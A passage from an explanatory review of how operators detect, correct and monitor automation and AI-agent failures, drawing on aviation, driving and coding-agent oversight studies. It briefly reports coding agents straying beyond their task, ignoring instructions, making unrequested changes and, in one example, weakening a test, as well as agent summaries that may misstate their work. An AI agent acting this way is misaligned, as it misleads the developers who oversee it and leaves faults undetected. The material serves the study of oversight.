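The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues seems to count against projection, because people bid about the same for the AI tool whether it had failed on simple diagrams or complex ones.

The bidding experiment is only weak evidence against the effect Dreyfuss and Raux found for failures, because it can't rule out one as large. Participants won 50 cents if the tool succeeded, so a drop of five percentage points in the expected chance of success, as in the mathematics experiment, should lower a bid by only 2.5 cents. The measured gap was a little over one cent, with a standard error of about the same size.

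Two other results suggest that difficulty mattered a little. Before and after the experiment, participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, and these ratings differed significantly depending on which diagrams the tool had failed on. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five failures on simple diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues found this second pattern while exploring the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. It may arise because people who know little about AI can judge how hard a task is for AI only by how hard it is for humans.

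Anthis and colleagues explain their main result by distinguishing alignment, which is how well the tool's behavior matches people's expectations, from clarity, which is how well people understand its limits. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach because users with correct expectations need fewer examples. In the diagram experiment, failures on simple diagrams were about as easy to spot as failures on complex ones, so clarity was probably similar in both groups.

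This may be why a single failure on a mathematics problem produced a clearer effect. People who have seen only one outcome have to guess the rest from assumptions about difficulty, whereas those shown ten diagrams in order of complexity could see much of the pattern for themselves. Anthis and colleagues propose to test the idea by making failures random or dependent on something obscure, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect an unclear pattern to put people off more than an unexpected one.

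### Expecting one general ability

People also seem to assume that an AI's abilities are more closely linked than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each of 16 sets of 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores.

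Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the score on a set of questions depends on *a* − *d*, where *a* is the student's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the set. They used this to infer, from the estimated scores, the ability each participant believed the other player had. They then compared a version with one ability for all topics with a version that had a separate ability for each topic.

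The version with separate abilities fitted better for both people and AI, so participants noticed strengths and weaknesses in each. But they believed an AI's abilities were much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, even though the true correlations were similar. Participants paired with a less accurate AI lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round. On average, they had already underestimated it at mathematics and video games, so their estimates for those topics became less accurate.

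Expecting a general ability may be more sensible than this suggests. The researchers chose language models separately for each topic to match the AI's scores to the human players'. Participants thought they were judging one AI, but they could have been seeing the scores of several. A single language model's abilities might be more closely related, in which case the participants' assumption would work better in ordinary use.

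However, people do not assume that performance on one task predicts performance on all others. Dreyfuss and Raux discuss a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues in which people generalised from a language model's performance in mathematics to physics, but not to literature. Most people would reason the same way about a student.

### One faulty aid among several

Many operators use several automated aids at once. A car may have one system that keeps its distance from the car ahead and another that keeps it in its lane. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe two ways a driver might react if the distance-keeping fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in that system, while one with system-wide trust also loses trust in the lane-keeping.

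In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, one more reliable than the other. The participants did not seem to judge each aid on its own record. In a related experiment, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), people tended to treat a perfectly reliable aid and an unreliable one as a unit. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*, Winter, Rice and colleagues describe this as a consistent result across several studies with simulated tasks.

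System-wide trust leads operators to misjudge both aids. If one aid is right every time and the other is right 70% of the time, an operator who pools the two records will think both are right 85% of the time. The operator will then check the perfect aid too often and the faulty one too little. However, tracking each aid separately takes attention, and Keller and Rice's participants also had to steer a drone.

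If a car's distance-keeping fails, whether the driver should also distrust its lane-keeping depends on the cause. If mud has covered a camera that both systems use, the driver should expect trouble from both, but if the fault is in the distance-keeping's own software, the lane-keeping may be fine. Drivers often can't tell which has happened, and watching both systems is safer until they can.

### From one AI to all of them

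After one system fails, some people expect failures from systems they have never used. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), by Dai, Wang and colleagues, reports four experiments in different settings. In each, an error by one AI led people to expect errors from other AI systems, more so than when a human made a comparable error. This seemed to be because people believed AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

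That belief would explain why someone expects the same AI to repeat its error. It would explain why they distrust a different AI only if they also think AI systems are much alike. Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that people who had used one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. Moral judgements can also spread from one AI to others. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants who saw one AI behave harmfully thought worse of AI systems in general. This effect was stronger than the effect on their opinion of humans after one person behaved badly.

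It can be fair to generalise more from an AI's error than from a person's. Copies of the same AI model share the same weaknesses, whereas two nurses who trained together can still make quite different mistakes. Products with different names may also run on the same model. A developer who switches coding agents after a bad failure should expect some of the same failures if the new agent is built on the same model.

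## How experience of earlier failures speeds correction

An operator who has corrected a failure once can often correct it faster when it happens again. Suppose an AI agent writes code that calls a function that the latest version of a library no longer has. The first time this happens, a developer may spend 40 minutes working out that the agent is following the library's old documentation. When the same error message appears a week later, the developer gives the agent the current documentation and has working code in five minutes.

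### What a handled failure leaves behind

The developer now has a cue that identifies the problem (the error message), a likely cause (the old documentation) and a response that worked.

Operators often learn less than this from a failure. A developer who discards the agent's code and writes their own will recognise the error message next time, but still won't know what causes it. In *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, Shorrock and Straeter (2004) reviewed the research and interviewed 30 air traffic staff for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency. They found that air traffic controllers are often in this position. After a fault, controllers keep the aircraft apart while engineers look for the cause. One controller complained that controllers never hear what happened to their fault reports, many of which end with the comment "problem not found".

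The cue can be indirect. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Some treated an unusually long run as a sign that an agent was straying from its task. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, explained in 1983 why recognising a problem saves so much time. In rule-based performance, a person recognises a situation and applies a rule they already have, such as "if this error message appears, supply the current documentation". In knowledge-based performance, no rule fits, so the person has to reason from what they know about how the system works. They have to think of possible causes, predict what each would produce, and test the predictions, all while keeping track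 of what they have ruled out. (Rasmussen also described skill-based performance, which covers practised actions that need little thought, such as steering.)

The British psychologist James Reason built on this distinction in his 1990 book *Human Error*. He argued that people facing a problem first look for a familiar pattern, and usually reason from scratch only when no stored rule has worked.

This is usually a good policy. Suppose the familiar fix takes five minutes to try, and finding the cause from scratch takes 40. If *q* is the chance that the familiar cause is responsible again, a developer who tries the familiar fix first will spend an average of

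5 + (1 − *q*) × 40 minutes

This average is less than 40 minutes whenever *q* is above 1/8, and it is 13 minutes when *q* is 80%. The familiar fix is therefore worth trying even when it probably won't work, as long as a wrong fix does no harm and the developer can tell that it has failed.

Operators can also write what they have learned into an agent's configuration. Dhanorkar's participants set up their agents based partly on failures they had met before or could imagine. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file of instructions that the agent read before starting work. If a rule like this works, nobody has to correct that failure again, including colleagues who never saw it. But agents didn't always follow their instructions, and most participants relied on instructions they typed for each task instead of keeping permanent ones.

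### First failures and later ones

If experience of earlier failures speeds correction, the lack of it should help explain the first-failure effect. Slides hosted by NASA attribute the effect to surprise, because the operator does not expect the automation to fail at all.

Surprise slows people down even when they know what to do. In a 2000 review of braking studies, Marc Green estimated that drivers who know a signal to brake is coming take 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to respond. They take about 1.25 seconds to respond to the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly moves into their path. An earlier automation failure can therefore help operators in two ways, by teaching them a response and by making them expect to need it.

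The harm done by a first failure also depends on the kind of failure. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had people diagnose faults in a simulated process with an aid that was right several times in a row. The aid then gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly made people slower. When the aid gives no diagnosis, operators at least know they have to make one themselves. The experiment measured responses to a first failure, so it can't show how much better people would have done on the next one.

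Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a related difference among 18 people choosing targets to engage in a simulated military task. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. When it was right 60% of the time, errors harmed performance with both kinds of aid. The study is also weak evidence about first failures, because participants encountered many errors over the session.

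The life-support experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. Nine of 44 students accepted a wrong diagnosis at the first failure, and two of 44 did at the second. These numbers are small, and if the earlier failure had made no difference, a gap at least this big in either direction would still arise by chance about 5% of the time.

Hergeth and colleagues (2017) studied first failures among drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself but sometimes asked the driver to take over. Before the test, some drivers read a description of these requests, some practised responding to one, some did both, and some did neither. All then faced two takeovers. The preparation improved performance more in the first takeover than in the second, which suggests that unprepared drivers learned much of what they needed from a single experience. The unprepared drivers also trusted the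 car more than the other groups did, both before and after the drive.

Hergeth's experiment mostly measured how well drivers corrected a problem, because the car signaled when to act. Drivers whose car fails without warning also have to notice the failure, and may learn more slowly. The researchers point out that most earlier takeover studies had trained participants beforehand, which may have hidden the first-failure effect.

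In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. But practice could explain much of this. By the second takeover, drivers are more used to the simulator's pedals, know what the alert sounds like, and have learned that the experiment includes emergencies. To isolate the effect of having seen a failure, an experimenter would need to give all drivers the same practice at taking over but let only some of them see the automation fail.

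Experience also helps less if the next failure is of a different kind. Sanchez's participants, for example, rarely caught the deer-warning system's one error of the type they hadn't experienced.

Operators can even respond more slowly to a later failure if it arrives while they are still busy with an earlier one. Psychologists call this cognitive lock-up. In an experiment published in 2016, 85 people monitoring automated aircraft functions reacted more slowly to a failure that followed another than to the initial one. People with better working memory and sustained attention were less affected. One fault often causes several others, so an operator may face a second failure seconds after the first, before having a chance to learn from it.

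### Recovering without a diagnosis

Operators often correct a failure without knowing its cause. Nikolic and Sarter gave pilots a one-hour flight in which three events were likely to cause trouble with the automation, and compared what the pilots did with an ideal sequence of steps. The pilots seldom followed that sequence. They rarely diagnosed a problem, partly because they had little time and didn't know enough about the automation. They often used inefficient, general-purpose recoveries instead.

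*Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), an earlier account of the study, describes the participants as Boeing 747-400 pilots who completed the flight successfully overall but varied widely in how they coped. Poor feedback from the automation delayed their detection of disturbances and let some grow worse. Late detection also leaves a pilot less time to diagnose the problem.

An operator can recover in several ways without a full diagnosis. Tom Kontogiannis, who studied how people recover from errors in human-machine systems, distinguished three in 1999:

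- **Backward recovery** returns the system to the state it was in before the error.
- **Forward recovery** takes the system to a stable intermediate state, which gives the operator time to find a better solution.
- **Compensatory recovery** uses backup equipment to reach the original goal by another route.

Backward recovery includes restoring yesterday's version of a program. Forward recovery includes levelling off an aircraft while the crew works out what the autopilot is doing, and compensatory recovery includes switching to a second radio when the main one fails.

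These methods require less knowledge than a repair. A pilot can level the aircraft after almost any autopilot failure, so a response learned from one failure can be useful in many others. But the methods don't reveal the cause, and an operator who uses only these methods may face the same failure again.

### Falling back to simpler automation or manual control

If an automated mode behaves strangely, the operator can switch to a simpler one with fewer things to go wrong. At one of the centres that Shorrock and Straeter describe, controllers who lose the system that combines several radars can select a single radar instead. This restores the picture quickly, but it may cover less of the airspace, aircraft entering the sector don't stand out as they normally would, and the automatic collision warning stops working until the full system returns. Controllers therefore have to find conflicts by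 eye while also dealing with a fault.

Some experiments suggest that people recover faster from automation failures if the automation leaves more of the task to them. In a 1999 study by Endsley and Kaber, people took over fastest if they had been generating and choosing the options themselves and the automation only carried them out. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic with one of two aids. One highlighted aircraft that might conflict and left the response to the student, while the other resolved conflicts by itself. Both aids missed the same six of 30 conflicts, and students with the highlighting aid resolved the missed conflicts faster.

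But these people had been doing more of the work all along. An operator who drops to a simpler level after a failure doesn't instantly gain the awareness they would have had from working at that level for the past hour. The switch also adds to their work, and the students in Griffiths's experiment resolved fewer missed conflicts when their workload was above their own average.

Operators also do not necessarily choose a simpler level of automation. Nikolic and Sarter found that pilots relied on high levels of automation to deal with the consequences of an error. For instance, a pilot who has drifted off course might reprogram the flight management system when turning the heading knob would be quicker. People may prefer the method they use every day, even when a simpler one would suit the emergency better.

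Taking full manual control is the most extreme way to fall back. It makes sense if delay is dangerous and the operator can do the job by hand. A driver whose car is heading for a barrier should grab the wheel before trying to work out why. But Trippe and Mauro, in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed pilots' reports of surprising automation and concluded that recovery need not involve a return to manual control. If the autopilot is following a wrongly entered altitude, the pilot can enter the right one.

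Taking manual control also doesn't help if the person and the automation rely on the same faulty information. For example, if a blocked sensor gives a false airspeed, a pilot who disconnects the autopilot but flies by that reading will make the same mistake.

Returning to automation can take longer than leaving it. One air traffic centre in Shorrock and Straeter's report switches to manual operation if its flight-data system hasn't recovered within six minutes. To return to electronic operation, the centre may have to stop new traffic from entering its airspace, and on a busy day full recovery may not be possible until late at night. An operator who has experienced this may reasonably wait a little longer before switching to manual operation, because some faults clear up by themselves.

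### Undoing the last change

If a system worked yesterday and fails today, the operator can undo whatever changed in between. Air traffic engineers sometimes reinstall an earlier version of their software, which may restore service and tests whether the new version caused the fault. If the fault remains, they can look for another cause.

If the fault disappears, the new version may well have caused it. But reinstalling software usually involves a restart, and the restart alone may have cleared the fault. The fault may also have been about to clear by itself. Like the crew at Kegworth, the engineer has seen an improvement follow an action, and may credit the wrong part of the action. The engineer can check by putting the new version back and seeing if the fault returns, but few people will want to do this with a system that controls air traffic.

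The new version may also have exposed an older fault without causing it. Suppose an agent speeds up a program, and two parts of it then start to overwrite each other's data. Undoing the change stops the overwriting but leaves the older fault in place, so the program will fail again when someone else speeds it up or runs it on a faster computer.

Developers who supervise agents often have to undo more than the last change. One of Dhanorkar's participants found that correcting an agent in the middle of a task didn't work, so they would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting probably works because it removes the agent's earlier mistakes from the material it is working with. But the new run can produce different code throughout, so the developer has to review all of it again. Participants said they also had to review the code again after asking an agent to fix a single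 fault, because it might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. This extra review can take up the time an operator saves on the correction.

Some actions also can't be undone. A developer can restore a file from a backup, but can't unsend an email that an agent has sent to a customer.

### Matching a known case

In a 1980 work on accidents in process plants, Frank Lees described how operators diagnose faults. For a frequent fault, they may respond to the first alarm with a rule of thumb. For other faults, they compare the pattern on the control panel with patterns they remember, work through a series of if-then questions, or change something and watch what happens. Experience makes rules of thumb and pattern comparison possible, and these are also the fastest methods.

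Rules learned from earlier failures fail when a new cause produces a familiar symptom. Shorrock and Straeter warn that faults with similar symptoms can give controllers and engineers a false sense of security. Reason called the resulting errors "strong but wrong", because a rule that has worked many times comes to mind easily even when it doesn't apply. Gawron's review for MITRE likewise lists a long-held pattern of interpretation and action among the conditions that promote error. The most experienced operators may therefore be the most confident in a wrong diagnosis.

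An operator can recognise a symptom without knowing which of its possible causes is present. Shorrock and Straeter describe a Texas International DC-9 whose stall warning went off during take-off from Denver. The crew had experienced false stall warnings before, and the airspeed and nose angle were normal, but they abandoned the take-off. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, injuring some of the passengers. This warning was also false, but the crew had only moments to choose, and continuing could have been disastrous if it had been real.

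The familiar fix may also hide a fault without repairing it. One engineer interviewed for the Eurocontrol report gave this warning about fixes that seem to eliminate a problem. For example, a developer might remember that an agent's program once failed because of a brief network fault and that retrying fixed it. If the program now crashes after recording each payment, retrying will make the error message disappear but charge the customer twice.

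This can reverse the earlier calculation in favour of trying the familiar fix first. Suppose there is still an 80% chance that the familiar cause is responsible. If it isn't, suppose the fix hides the fault half the time, and the hidden fault later costs eight hours (480 minutes) to put right. The average cost of trying the fix first is now

5 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 480) = 57 minutes

The developer would have done better to spend 40 minutes finding the cause. If they could first run a two-minute check that always distinguishes the two causes, the average time would be 2 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40, or 14 minutes. Remembering how to tell similar failures apart is therefore much more useful than remembering the fix alone.

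Habits can also persist after the operator knows that something has failed. In a simulation by Low and Donohoe (2001), air traffic controllers who lost their radar kept scanning the blank display for a while, much as they had before. In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, Youmans and Ohlsson ran two experiments on a simulated machine with backup instruments. A backup is useful only if operators switch their attention to it when the main instrument fails, and operators with previous training adapted less well than they could have. Experience of normal operation can therefore slow correction, even though experience of failures usually speeds it up.

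### Comparing with an independent source

An operator who isn't sure what has failed can check a second source of information. An air traffic controller who sees a strange radar picture can ask the controller at the next desk whether theirs looks the same. If the labels of two aircraft may have been swapped, the controller can ask one pilot to press a button that makes that aircraft stand out on the radar. Operators can learn from experience which source to consult and what answer to expect.

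The second source has to be able to differ from the first when the first is wrong. If both controllers' displays use the same faulty radar data, their agreement rules out a fault confined to one display, but not a fault in the data.

Developers often check an agent's code against test results, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found that participants often treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One asked the agent to run the tests and show the results, because these were easier to review than the code. Another imagined never reading the code, provided people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they covered everything the product was meant to do. That condition is hard to meet, because a test can catch only the kinds of error it checks for.

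Suppose an agent produces 1,000 pieces of code, of which 900 are correct and pass their tests. If the tests catch 80 of the 100 faulty pieces, the other 20 also pass, so about 2% of the code that passes is faulty. Now suppose the agent also wrote the tests and misunderstood the task in the same way both times. If these tests catch only 30 faulty pieces, 70 pass, and about 7% of the code that passes is faulty, although the passed tests look the same to the developer in both cases.

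Experience can make this problem worse through learned carelessness, because code that passes its tests usually causes no visible trouble. After a failure, the developer may ask the agent to add a test for that error, which makes the same error easy to catch next time but doesn't help catch others.

Participants used other sources that were even less independent. Several treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and some skimmed its summary of the changes. One participant gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more if the agents agreed.

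Agreement between two agents is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each agent gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and they always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 810 tasks and both wrong on 10, so about 1% of their shared answers will be wrong. If they have half their errors in common, they will both be right on 850 tasks and both wrong on 50, so almost 6% of their shared answers will be wrong.

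Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary because developers can't fully check everything that agents produce. The researchers relied on developers' accounts of what they did and didn't measure how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Participants were also mostly giving agents small tasks in the summer of 2025, and people who supervise longer tasks may need other methods.

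The shortcuts are hardest to use well in unfamiliar work, where the developer has no earlier failures to compare with. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They had read every line, and the code "looked legit", but they admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code.

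## How a revised model changes where and how often operators check

After learning from a failure, an operator has a new estimate of the automation's reliability, a new understanding of its error boundary, or both. Neither helps much until it changes what the operator checks. How much the checking should change depends on the time and attention a check takes and the harm a failure does before anyone notices it.

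### How long to wait between checks

Suppose an AI agent keeps a company's customer records up to date all day, and a developer checks its work every *T* hours. Each check costs *c*, failures begin at a rate of *λ* per hour, and each failure does *k* of damage per hour until the developer finds it.

The developer makes 1/*T* checks per hour, at a cost of *c*/*T*. A failure is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it runs for *T*/2 hours before the next one and does *kT*/2 of damage. The total cost per hour is therefore about

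*c*/*T* + *kλT*/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−*c*/*T*² + *kλ*/2 = 0, so *T* = √(2*c*/(*kλ*))

If a check takes one minute (*c* = 1), each hour of undetected failure creates 60 minutes of repair work (*k* = 60), and the agent fails once in 100 hours (*λ* = 0.01), the best interval between checks is 1.83 hours. If a failure convinces the developer that the true rate is 0.04 failures per hour, the best interval falls to 0.91 hours, or about 55 minutes.

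Because of the square root, a failure rate four times as high only halves the interval between checks. Small mistakes about the rate also waste little time. A developer who kept checking every 1.83 hours when the rate was really 0.04 would lose 2.74 minutes per hour instead of 2.19, which is 25% more than necessary. But a developer who believes that the agent fails once in 10,000 hours, when it really fails once in 100, will wait 18 hours between checks and lose about five times the minimum. Developers can easily make a mistake that large after a long clean record if they checked only a little of the work behind it.

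The formula assumes that failures are rare and begin at a steady rate, that damage builds up evenly, and that a check always reveals a failure, which the developer then fixes at once. Real checks can miss failures. If each check has only a 50% chance of revealing the failure, the failure runs for an average of 1.5 intervals instead of half of one, and the best interval falls from 1.83 hours to 1.05. If the damage happens all at once, as when an agent sends a customer the wrong email, no later check can prevent it, so the developer has to check before the agent acts.

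Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied a related problem in which a supervisor samples a process and resets its controls after each sample. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for choosing the wait between samples that brings the highest payoff. It uses Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates the value of information before it is collected. The supervisor considers each reading the next sample might give, how they would respond, and how much better off they would be on average. By this reasoning, even an informative check has no value if it couldn't change what the operator does.

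Operators can check too often as well as too rarely, at least when sampling is their only job. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a randomly varying signal and penalized them for each sample they took and for inaccurate predictions. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when long intervals were best.

Sheridan and Rouse also worked out what each person would have had to believe about the signal for their choices to be nearly optimal. The same can be done for the developer by turning the formula round:

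*λ* = 2*c*/(*kT*²)

A developer who checks every hour is behaving as if the agent fails once in 30 hours. They may believe that, or they may correctly believe it fails once in 100 hours but think each failure does more than three times as much damage. An observer who knows only how often they check can't tell which they believe.

### Checking more in one condition and less in another

Now suppose the developer discovers that most of the agent's failures happen while it works on records that involve several time zones, which takes up a tenth of its hours. The failure rate is 0.082 per hour during that work and 0.002 during the rest, so the average is still 0.01.

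| What the developer knows | Interval during time-zone work | Interval during other work | Checks per 100 hours | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average rate | 1.83 hours | 1.83 hours | 55 | 1.10 minutes |
| The rate for each kind of work | 0.64 hours | 4.08 hours | 38 | 0.75 minutes |

The calculation assumes that the agent works on each kind of record for long stretches. The better-informed developer makes 31% fewer checks and loses 31% less to failures. Someone who counted only total checks would conclude that this developer had become careless.

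A failure can therefore raise or lower the total amount of checking. The operator should check more if the failure raises the estimated failure rate everywhere, but can often check less if it shows that nearly all the failures come from one kind of work. Evidence about where people look is more informative than the total, and some of the earlier experiments provide it. Sanchez's participants watched the road more when the deer warning was in the state they had learned to doubt, and Beggiato and Krems's drivers did less of their second task in situations like one that had already surprised them.

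### What attracts an operator's attention

Operators with several displays in front of them don't calculate intervals. The SEEV model describes where people look, using four influences that give it its name:

- **Salience** is how strongly something stands out. A flashing light has more of it than a steady one.
- **Effort** is the work of moving attention there, such as turning the head or opening another file.
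- **Expectancy** is how likely the person thinks they are to find new information there.
- **Value** is how much that information matters.

In its simplest form, the attractiveness of a place is

salience − effort + expectancy + value

with a weight on each term. Experience of failures mainly affects expectancy and value, while the design of the equipment largely fixes salience and effort.

Suppose a developer can look at an agent's summary or at the changes it made to the tests. With made-up numbers and equal weights, the summary scores 3 − 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 because it is easy to see and read and usually contains something new. The test changes are important but buried, and the developer expects to find nothing new there, so they score 1 − 2 + 0 + 3 = 2. If the developer divides their attention in proportion to the scores, the test changes get 29% of it. When the developer then discovers that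 the agent has weakened a test, expectancy for the test changes rises from 0 to 3, which raises their score to 5 and their share of attention to half.

The developer's tools could produce much of this shift without any failure. If they displayed changed tests at the top of the screen, the effort of reaching them would drop from 2 to 0, and they would get 44% of the attention. A developer who has learned where to check may also still look elsewhere because the right place is hard to reach.

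Wickens and Sebok compared the SEEV model's predictions with pilots' eye movements in a realistic simulator of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. The correlation between how the model predicted pilots would divide their attention and how they did was 0.85. This close match doesn't mean that the pilots looked in the right places. SEEV can predict bad scanning as well as good, since salience attracts attention whether or not it should.

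In a 2007 study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, twenty experienced airline pilots flew for about an hour in a 747-400 simulator while the researchers tracked their eyes. The flight included events designed to challenge the pilots' understanding of the automation. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the displays showing how they had set up the automation. They often didn't verify that a mode they had selected was active, or notice when the automation changed modes by itself.

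This is what SEEV would predict for a small display that rarely changes, particularly if the pilot has forgotten that the mode can matter. But sometimes the pilots looked at the mode display and still didn't understand what it meant for the aircraft. Sarter and colleagues traced the problems partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding and partly to automation that showed too little of what it was doing. A pilot who doesn't know what the display implies won't gain much from looking at it more often.

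Pilots also miss things they would understand at once if they noticed them. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested an extended model, N-SEEV (the N is for noticing), against studies of how often pilots missed unexpected events that affected safety. People can easily miss a change that is faint, unexpected and away from where they are looking, a problem called change blindness. A pilot who has seen a particular failure before half expects it, which removes one of those three disadvantages.

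### Deciding that something is a failure

A check often produces ambiguous evidence. An odd-looking piece of code might be wrong, or it might be a sensible way to do something unusual, so the operator needs a threshold for stepping in. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s, shows where to set that threshold.

Let *p* be the believed chance that an output is a failure. Let *C*ᵢ be the cost of a false intervention, in which the operator overrides an output that was correct, and *C*ₘ the cost of letting a failure through. The operator should intervene when the evidence is more than *β* times as likely to come from a failure as from a correct output, where

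*β* = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*C*ᵢ/*C*ₘ)

If a false intervention wastes 10 minutes, a missed failure wastes 60, and the operator thinks 5% of outputs are failures, then *β* = 19 × 1/6, or about 3.2. If a bad week raises that estimate to 20%, *β* falls to 4 × 1/6, or 0.67. The operator should now intervene even when the evidence slightly favours the output being correct, because a miss wastes six times as much time as a false intervention.

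How many false interventions this produces depends on how well the operator can tell failures from correct outputs. Suppose correct outputs vary in how suspicious they look, following a bell curve, and failures follow the same curve shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations. The best threshold is then *β*'s natural logarithm divided by 1.5, plus 0.75. It falls from 1.52 to 0.48 standard deviations above the average correct output:

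| Believed failure rate | Threshold | Failures caught | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.52 | 49% | 6% |
| 20% | 0.48 | 85% | 32% |

If the failure rate has risen to 20%, lowering the threshold reduces the time lost per 1,000 outputs from about 110 hours to 73. But if the rate is still 5% and the bad week was chance, an operator using the lower threshold catches 18 more failures but overrides 239 more correct outputs, and the time lost rises from about 36 hours to 58.

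Overreacting to bad luck can therefore be as harmful as ignoring a real change, and people's estimates can swing widely. In the two-kernel example, the reliability estimate fell from 81% to 42% after a second failure in a row. An operator who moved the threshold to match would override a large share of correct outputs until the estimate recovered.

Lowering the threshold also doesn't help the operator tell failures from correct outputs. They catch more failures, but they also intervene more often when the automation is right. Knowing when the automation fails is better, because the operator can lower the threshold only where failures are common. With the ship-identifying aid, for example, they could lower it in fog and raise it in clear weather.

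An operator with an alarm likewise needs one threshold for when it sounds and another for when it is silent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, the operator's response to a sounding alarm, and reliance, the operator's response to silence. Setting an alarm to sound more often produces more false alarms but usually makes its silence more trustworthy.

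### Whether missed failures show complacency

When an operator misses a failure, investigators often say that they had become complacent. Researchers disagree about what it would take to show this.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and attributed complacency to how operators divide their attention. It occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Neglected manual tasks go wrong visibly, whereas the automated task usually runs correctly without help, so the operator pays less attention to it. On this account, an operator needn't be lazy or careless to become complacent. They may even look at the right display without taking in what it shows, as several of Reichenbach's students seem to have done.

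Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not by itself show that an operator was complacent, because even an operator who divides their attention perfectly will miss some. In the first example above, the developer's best policy was to check every 1.83 hours. If a failure did all its damage in the first ten minutes, that developer would catch it in time only about 9% of the time. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked and find that they checked less often. Moray later called an operator who checks at the best rate eutactic, and one who checks too often sceptical.

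Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame that the word "complacency" carries. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they warn that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, engineers at the University of Toronto, tried to supply the missing benchmark. They repeated a 1993 experiment in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had inferred complacency mainly from missed failures, this time tracking participants' eye movements. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), they compared those movements with a calculated optimum.

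The 24 participants did three equally important tasks in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep the aircraft within a rectangle, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched four engine gauges. Automation normally reset a gauge that showed an abnormal value. If it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to reset it before the gauge reset itself, and nobody told them if they missed the failure.

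Each ten-minute block contained 16 abnormal readings. Automation that was 87.5% reliable missed two of them, leaving those for the participant to catch, and automation that was 56.25% reliable missed seven. Reliability stayed at one level for some participants and switched between the two after every block for others. Participants whose automation was always 87.5% reliable detected the smallest share of its failures and looked at the gauges least.

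To find out how often participants should have looked at each display, Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that each look takes a second, so the three displays could share at most one look per second. They had a few people look at one display at a time, in step with a metronome, and measured how badly each task went at different rates. The combination of rates with the best overall performance was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft's position every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. It was almost identical for both levels of reliability.

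This seems to contradict the square-root formula, which recommends fewer checks when failures are rarer. The difference arises because Bagheri and Jamieson scored missed failures as a percentage, so missing two out of two counted as much as missing seven out of seven. Each failure of the more reliable automation therefore counted three and a half times as much, which cancelled out the effect of its rarity. If every missed failure had counted equally, people with the more reliable automation should have looked at the gauges less, as they did. Whether they looked too little therefore depends on how they understood the instruction that the tasks were equally important.

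By Bagheri and Jamieson's measure, the group whose automation was constantly highly reliable looked at the gauges too little, while those whose automation varied in reliability did not differ significantly from the optimum. But nearly everyone divided their attention imperfectly overall. All the groups tended to look at the fuel too much and at the aircraft's position too little, which is unrelated to trust in the automation.

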